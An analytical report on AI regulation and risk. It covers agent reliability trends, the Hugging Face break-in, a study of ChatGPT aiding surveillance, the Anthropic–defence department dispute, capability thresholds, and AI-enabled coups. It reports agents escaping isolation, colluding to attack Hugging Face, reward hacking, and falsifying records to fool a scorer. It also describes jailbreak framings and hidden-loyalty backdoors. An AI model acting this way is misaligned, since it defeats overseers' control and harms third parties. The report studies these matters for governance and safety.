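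For any one task, this difference may be mostly a matter of timing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Metavert reports that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the ratio between them stays roughly constant, and that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that pace, a fivefold gap takes about ten months to close. If a model completes a task half the time today, a model ten months later would complete it 80% of the time. On the illustrative curve, reaching 99% would take about 2.7 years.

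Errors on a given task should therefore become rarer, as they did in face matching. But people will probably give better models longer tasks, which they still often fail. Reported success rates may also be too high. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, a review judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, which it attributes to reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

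### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the tests would show the models' full abilities.

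METR investigated with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tests that were impossible to pass legitimately, and were trying to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

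Many of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. They continued the attack because they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

METR read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and found that they had identified the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat. Of the 533 agents active in the message system when the attack began, more than 90% took part, though a few refused and some tried to stop the others. Early accounts had made the incident sound more innocent. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In its technical report, OpenAI called the actions unintended and a by-product of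 trying to solve the tests.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They falsified records of their own actions to fool the scorer.

OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The investigators spent six days at the company and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The incident is also weaker evidence about products that people can buy, because the main model was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI says its ordinary ChatGPT settings can cut the tendency to attack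 infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100.

### Whether misalignment is a new kind of unreliability

The incident can reasonably be called a product failure. OpenAI wanted agents that would attempt a test, stay within its limits and stop if it was impossible, but did not reliably get them. The agents also acted on a factual mistake about the scorer. OpenAI's remedies include stronger isolation, closer monitoring and training models to stop safely when a task is broken, which are ordinary responses to a malfunction. Existing law is also easier to use against a faulty product, as Raji and colleagues argued.

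But correcting their mistaken belief that the scorer checked their methods would not have made the agents trustworthy. With the correct belief, they would probably have submitted their false solutions and left Hugging Face alone. If the scorer had checked, they would have been right about it and had the same reason to attack. Hugging Face's safety depended more on the agents' goals than on the accuracy of their beliefs.

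Improvement also affects harm from misalignment differently. For a face matcher, improvement mostly means fewer false matches. A weaker agent given an impossible test would have failed it without breaking into anything, but these agents were skilled enough to do more harm. OpenAI reports that the reward hacks it sees have become more complex as its models have become more capable. It also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the main model.

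General-purpose AI is also harder to test, because agents can falsify the records of their own actions. METR found such falsification in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these were small experiments, and more careful falsification might have escaped notice. A police force can test a face matcher without worrying that the software will alter the results.

The incident therefore counts as "unreliability" only if that word includes failing to stay within limits that people set. Staying within limits has to be measured separately from success rate, because a rule that approved any agent above a certain success rate could approve one that succeeds by cheating. One incident involving a prototype does not show that harm from misalignment must grow with capability. Greater capability does not automatically reduce that harm either, though OpenAI's own figures suggest that safeguards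 can reduce it a great deal.

### Asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance

A city can ban its police from using face recognition because the product has a recognisable purpose. A chatbot has no fixed purpose, and the kind of help it gives a student with a programming exercise can also help somebody build a surveillance system.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (October 2026), Hussain and Nicholas Vincent tested how readily ChatGPT gives such help. They tested only this chatbot, using the public website without logging in between March and May 2026. OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model visitors to that site receive.

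Hussain wrote 110 requests with the help of another company's model. Half asked for help in plain language, and half were jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards with a framing such as a fictional story or a false claim of authority. Hussain read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantive help. ChatGPT did so for 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 66% overall.

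| Type of request | Number | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Combining several surveillance methods | 12 | 92% |
| Planning cameras and sensors | 15 | 80% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 71% |
| Inferring private facts about people | 16 | 69% |
| Writing surveillance software | 17 | 65% |
| Automating surveillance with little human review | 15 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |

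One plain request was for a product that would secretly profile employees. The answer described how to estimate which employees were likely to file complaints, and added a note about complying with privacy law. In another case, ChatGPT said it could not help suppress political dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would identify protest organisers.

Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to find out what kinds of answer were possible, so these percentages do not measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The plain requests and the jailbreaks also described different tasks, so the gap between their results does not measure how much jailbreaking helps. One person judged the answers, although ratings from two language models matched those judgments 85% to 96% of the time. The judgments record whether an answer contained usable instructions and give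 little indication of how dangerous or effective the instructions would be.

Hussain accepts that much of this information already appears in manuals and online forums, but argues that the chatbot contributes by combining it and adapting it to what the user wants. This seems likely to matter most to people with little technical skill. The study did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

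Many of the requests could also have come from legitimate users. Designing a system that recognises faces on 500 cameras at once could be work for an airport or for a secret police force. A company cannot tell which from the request alone, and if it refused all such requests it would turn away honest engineers. It can sometimes learn the purpose from how people use their accounts. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool that searched social media for human rights protests.

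Use-based rules can still apply to whoever does the surveillance. Hussain notes that the EU's AI Act prohibits some deployed systems but may not cover the advice that makes them cheaper to build. The Act's limits on live identification apply to a police force whether it bought the software or had a chatbot write it. But governments lose a convenient point of control. San Francisco could find out what its police had bought, but neither a city nor a model's developer can easily watch everyone who might ask a chatbot to write similar software.

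### Harm from incentives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people usually divide AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it unethically. Their accident category would include both error harm and misalignment harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it and how those incentives shape the technology. From this perspective, harm can occur even if the system works and nobody obviously misuses it.

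Some historians think Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which made a defensive decision look like preparation for attack. AI could have a similar effect if it made missile submarines easier to find. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

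Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a technical accident. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that if it was oversensitive, the car would look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. These pressures do not excuse the engineers, but replacing them might have changed little while the pressures remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

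Face recognition has structural risks too. Axon cited other organisations' use of the technology as one reason to resume its own work. Competition probably matters more for general-purpose AI because rival companies and armies use the same models. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. If every country reasoned this way, mutual suspicion could be enough to start an arms race.

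The Hugging Face incident shows that these categories can be hard to apply. The agents' behaviour fits the accident category, but people at OpenAI also missed warnings. One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and in June staff decided they did not need to stop a test in which agents were misusing an internal system. The published reports do not show whether commercial pressure affected those decisions. OpenAI expects many other models to reach similar abilities soon, so caution at one company would not remove the risk.

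### Anthropic and the US defence department

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, involved arguments about both reliability and misuse. The department uses Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis and planning operations. Fortune (2026) reported that in early 2026 the department asked Anthropic to allow use "for any lawful purpose" by removing two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

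In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons for refusing. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that it is legal only to the extent that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so this argument becomes stronger as AI improves.

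He made a different argument about fully autonomous weapons. They might become critical to national defence, he wrote, but current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, and that such weapons also need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist.

| Limit | Anthropic's stated reason | With a perfectly reliable model |
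|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | Threat to democratic values and liberties | Remains, and probably grows |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Models make too many mistakes | Falls away |
| Fully autonomous weapons | No adequate oversight or guardrails | Remains until somebody provides them |

Anthropic's limit on weapons resembles Axon's "not yet" about face recognition on body cameras. It gives the department a condition to meet, and if a future model met it, Anthropic could be left with only the argument about oversight. People who think that machines should never decide to kill would want a different rule.

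Negotiations failed. Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to use emergency production powers to force Anthropic to drop the limits, and to label the company a "supply chain risk". That label lets the government bar its contractors from using a company's products. Anthropic said new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either limit, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws.

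The government's defence in court turned the argument about reliability against Anthropic by treating a supplier's ethical limits as a defect in the product. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and said that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

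The concern has some merit, because commanders need to know what their tools will do, and Anthropic accepts that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. But a contract that excludes two uses in advance is fairly predictable, and, as Amodei acknowledged, a department that disliked its terms could choose another supplier. Unexpected refusals are better evidence of unreliability. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited.

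In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. The majority held that this law did not require hostile intent by the supplier, while the dissenting judge thought that it did. The majority also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send it updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the version already in use.

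Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic. They argued that the Pentagon decided first and found its reasons afterwards, and warned that companies will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

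The department can also turn to Anthropic's competitors, which is the kind of pressure Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind. OpenAI agreed in February to supply models for the department's classified systems. Hussain describes the agreement as an attempt to rule out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous targeting through contract terms and cloud-only deployment. If those terms hold, the department has accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it rejected from Anthropic. Otherwise, Anthropic's refusal will have changed who supplies the technology more than how the government uses it.

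## Rules that still bind when systems are capable

Anthropic could refuse to allow the US defence department two uses of its model, but it could not stop the department from buying another company's model. A law can bind all suppliers and users at once. However, some laws stop restricting a system once it becomes good enough, while others become stricter as it improves.

| Rule | What happens as the system improves | Where it can fail |
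|---|---|---|
| Accuracy floor: permits a system that scores above a set level | Stops restricting once systems pass the level | Says nothing about how people use a good system |
| Ban or purpose limit: forbids certain uses or users | Keeps its force | Somebody has to find and punish breaches |
| Limit on data: restricts what an agency may collect, keep or combine | Keeps its force | May arrive after agencies have come to depend on the data |
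| Capability trigger: adds duties once a system can do a specified dangerous thing | Tightens | Whoever judges the system may not want to admit that it has crossed the line |
| Duty to prove fitness for the actual use | Applies again to each new version and use | A system can be fit for a harmful purpose |

Virginia requires police face recognition software to find at least 98% of true matches. An accuracy floor like this stops constraining systems once they can meet it. On METR's trend, AI agents could meet even a 99% floor in about three years on a task they now complete half the time.

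Rules that limit what AI systems may be used for still apply when the systems improve, but general-purpose models make breaches harder to find. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. An official could break the ban by asking a chatbot to rank benefit claimants by their social media posts. There would be no purchase of a special product to alert an inspector, who would need records of what the office had asked the chatbot to do.

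A limit on data avoids part of that problem, because a model can only combine records that somebody has kept. Britain, for example, requires the deletion of DNA profiles of most people without convictions, and a rule like this binds an agency however good its software becomes. For general-purpose AI, the most useful limits would cover the location and browsing records that agencies can buy. These limits will be harder to pass later, because better models make old records more valuable to whoever holds them.

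The duty to prove that a system is fit for its purpose also still applies when systems are capable. A hospital that has tested a chatbot on summarising notes has learned little about whether it can advise on doses, and the developer may replace the tested model within months. But this duty does not by itself prevent misuse, because a government could show that a tool for finding dissidents is fit for that purpose.

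### The EU's duties for the largest models

The AI Act's main measure of capability is the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and the European Commission can designate other models. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

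A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

A fixed threshold for training operations covers more models every year. American state laws set theirs ten times higher than Europe's. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the American threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be ordinary by then. A developer that finds a training method that needs less computation could also build a dangerous model below the threshold. The European Commission's power to add such models helps, provided it learns about them in time.

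### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

AI companies' own thresholds mostly describe what a model can do instead of how much training it took. OpenAI's set is called the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
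- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August 2026 the company decided it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. Further tests persuaded OpenAI that it had. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. In a separate assessment, Astra wrote an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a file.

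On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and had kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. But only a small group of testers received access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

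The restrictions can also affect honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse and slow or stop it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Unlike an accuracy floor, this trigger could restrict a model because it had become better. It is less clear whether it restricted Astra enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made eight attempts would get at least one past the model's refusals about half the time. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts, so the real odds of success should be lower.

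OpenAI also tested for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and left tempting security targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about, so it is weaker evidence of how the models would behave in situations nobody has thought of. OpenAI wrote the threshold and alone decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

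### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company that sets its own capability threshold can also change what happens when a model reaches it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

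In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and better models were available by the time such studies finished.
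- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards at higher levels may be impossible for one company to achieve. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security good enough to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore keeps two lists, one of the steps it plans to take whatever its rivals do and a more demanding one that it recommends to the whole industry. It promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a "highly capable" model it has built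 or is about to build, and this promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, and it has not yet matched them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

A model qualifies as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

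Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments mean anything. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic board member used the same image to explain the change, describing a move to more flexible responses.

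The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also explain that if reaching a threshold triggers burdensome requirements, a company has a reason not to announce that it has reached it. They were critical of the new policy at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

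Their defence is fair to Anthropic, but it is also a strong argument against relying on voluntary triggers. Anthropic loosened the rule before reaching the levels where the rule would have been most burdensome. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* stressed that pauses no longer apply if the company does not think it is ahead. A legal trigger covering every competitor would remove that excuse, at least within one country.

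### Audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state to regulate the largest AI developers, after California and New York. It was the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* adds that developers must publish redacted audit reports. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

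Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the law as a shift from making companies describe their safety processes to making them show that the processes work as intended. This is a step towards a duty to prove fitness. But the audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether a hospital or police force has chosen a suitable model. An auditor may also find that a developer has followed its safety plan even if the plan is weak.

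The penalties are small too. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and begin in 2028. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of such a company's annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3% or more. Developers may worry more about bad publicity from an audit than about the fine.

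### How a small group could take power with AI

Most of these rules are meant to stop criminals, terrorists or the model itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who already have power, such as heads of government, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies. It argues that future systems that surpass human experts in areas like strategy, weapons design and hacking could let a few people, or even one, seize control of an established democracy.

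The simplest mechanism is replacing people. A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry them out and engineers to keep things running. Any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed only the ruler, the ruler would no longer need to persuade anyone to do them.

Suppose an illegal plan needs 200 people, each with a 2% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 10 people, that chance rises to about 82%. These figures are invented, and real conspirators pick people they trust and influence one another. But the calculation shows why many mildly reluctant people can restrain a ruler better than a few very brave ones.

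Another route is hidden loyalty. Someone inside an AI company, perhaps its chief executive, could secretly train a model to serve their own interests while it appeared to serve customers. The model might pass every test and act on this loyalty only after an army had put it in charge of robots or drones. If AI systems help to build their successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to later generations without further tampering. A government could install such a model without knowing that someone else could control it.

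The third mechanism is exclusive access. If AI begins to automate AI research, one company could move far ahead of its rivals, and a few people there would have AI systems that nobody else could match at strategy, hacking and weapons design. A head of government could get the same advantage by taking control of the leading project. Either could use it to weaken opponents for months before doing anything that looked like a coup.

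Nobody has staged a coup in this way, and current agents still fail at many long tasks, so this is a forecast. The argument about replacing people seems the most secure, because it needs only competent and obedient systems, which most customers want. Hidden loyalty requires deliberate and risky deception, but auditors could find it hard to detect, since agents have already falsified records to fool a scorer without anyone training them to. Exclusive access depends on how large a lead one company can get, which is disputed.

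The three researchers propose safeguards for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| AI replaces people who might refuse | Government and military AI must follow the law and must not be loyal to one person |
| Hidden loyalty | Outside audits of models and how developers trained them, and security against tampering |
| Exclusive access | Sharing the strongest systems with several institutions, and public oversight of AI projects |
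| Any of these | Governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers |

Making AI refuse illegal orders would restore some of the resistance that human staff provide. It would not help if the ruler changed the law first, as Hungary did with Pride marches. A model that followed Hungarian law would have had no grounds to refuse to identify the marchers, but a police officer might still have chosen to ignore them.

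### Why misuse rules rarely cover governments and developers

OpenAI's plan for Astra covers severe cyber harm from malicious users and from the model acting without permission. Against malicious users, OpenAI relies on refusals, classifiers and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. The company runs these safeguards and can switch them off, as it did with some safeguards in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. These safeguards can stop a customer, but they do not restrict OpenAI's own leaders or a government that the company has agreed to serve without them.

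Anthropic's policy recommends that developers whose AI can automate research restrict what every employee can do with it, "up to and including the company's CEO". But Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation if other developers do not. It does plan to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. The chief executive and another senior employee make the final decision on most of its risk reports.

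The laws also leave gaps. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. State laws in the US put duties on developers, not on the agencies that buy from them. Crowell & Moring notes that the federal scheme for the most advanced models is voluntary, and that it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training brings a model under it. The agency spies on foreign computer networks, so it is also likely to use the abilities the scheme is supposed to monitor.

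These gaps are partly deliberate. Armies and intelligence agencies have legitimate reasons to use capabilities that the public should not have, and a developer has to handle a dangerous model to test it. But the rules work only if the people they exempt behave well, and the risk of a coup comes from those people.

### The objection to restricting access

If exclusive access is dangerous, limiting the strongest models to approved users could make the danger worse. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known advocates of this view. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they worry more about people using it for their own ends than about a superintelligent system escaping control. *AI as Normal Technology* summarizes their advice to policymakers as "improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience means the ability to withstand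 and recover from harm, and diffusion means getting AI into wide use.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are widely known. The paper estimates that models anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore have to license new models, restrict downloadable ones, and perhaps control what researchers publish. It would have to do this again for each new technology, so its power would keep growing. The paper treats Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk as an early sign of this growth.

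Past cases lend some support to Kapoor and Narayanan. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software, fearing it would help criminals. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Free tools that automatically find software flaws have outperformed human experts for years, and they have helped defenders at least as much as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund similar defences, such as AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, to make biological attacks harder.

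One reply is that AI is too different for these comparisons. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but does not show that the essay is wrong. A stronger reply is that defenders need time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing models before release could provide this time, and even a few months could let software companies fix the flaws that a model like Astra finds. That supports a short restriction on the newest abilities, roughly what OpenAI says it is doing, but not a permanent one.

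*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a graduated version. Anyone could use deliberately limited models, even anonymously. Users of stronger models would register and accept conditions, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, for approved purposes. The paper also warns against restricting harmless systems out of fear of the strongest ones. Choosing who does the vetting would be difficult, because a government could exclude its critics and a company could favour its partners.

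Open access would not necessarily prevent concentration either. A downloaded model is of limited use to someone with one computer, while a company or state can run a huge number of copies at once. Resilience also works better against outsiders than against rulers. Secure software helps protect a hospital from criminals, but it does not stop the government from using AI to combine the location records it has bought on everyone. The essay admits that resilience also needs a government able to legislate, fund and coordinate, and that the American government is not known for doing these things well.

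Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan about power less than their language suggests. The first group wants several institutions to have the strongest systems, which Kapoor and Narayanan could partly support. They still disagree over whether the public should also have them immediately. If a model enables attacks that are easy to start and hard to defend against, giving it to everybody spreads danger along with power. A reasonable compromise would give early access to competing institutions, including courts, legislatures, opposition parties and independent researchers, and set an expiry date for each restriction on public access.

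### Enforcing a rule against a government

Whoever enforces a rule against a government has to be independent of it and has to find out about the breach.

| Rule | Who could enforce it against a government | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy floor | A court, using an independent laboratory's results | The system may honestly pass |
| Ban or purpose limit | A court, if somebody affected brings a case | Secrecy, or an exemption for national security |
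| Limit on data | A court or privacy regulator that can inspect databases | The agency buys the same data from a company |
| Capability trigger | The developer, by withholding the capability | The government threatens the developer or uses another |
| Duty to prove fitness | Auditors, courts, or a legislature that withholds money | Classified uses that outsiders cannot test |

Limits on data have worked best. In the British DNA case, the judges could rule without knowing how police used any particular profile, and officials could later count the records they deleted. It is much harder to establish whether an agency has misused a chatbot, because somebody would have to read what its staff asked and find out what they did with the answers. A law could require agencies to keep records of both and let a court or an independent inspector see them, even when the work is secret.

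Developers are poorly placed to enforce rules against their own government, because they depend on it for contracts and permits, and their refusal matters only if their rivals refuse too. Buying from several suppliers protects a government from one company's hidden control, but also makes it easier to replace a company that objects. A law setting the same terms for every supplier would avoid this problem.

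People inside an agency are often the first to know that it is breaking a rule, and some rules can be enforced only because one of them speaks up. Illinois protects employees of AI developers who raise safety concerns, but its law does not cover the officials who use the models. As AI takes over more of these officials' work, fewer of them will be in a position to notice violations.
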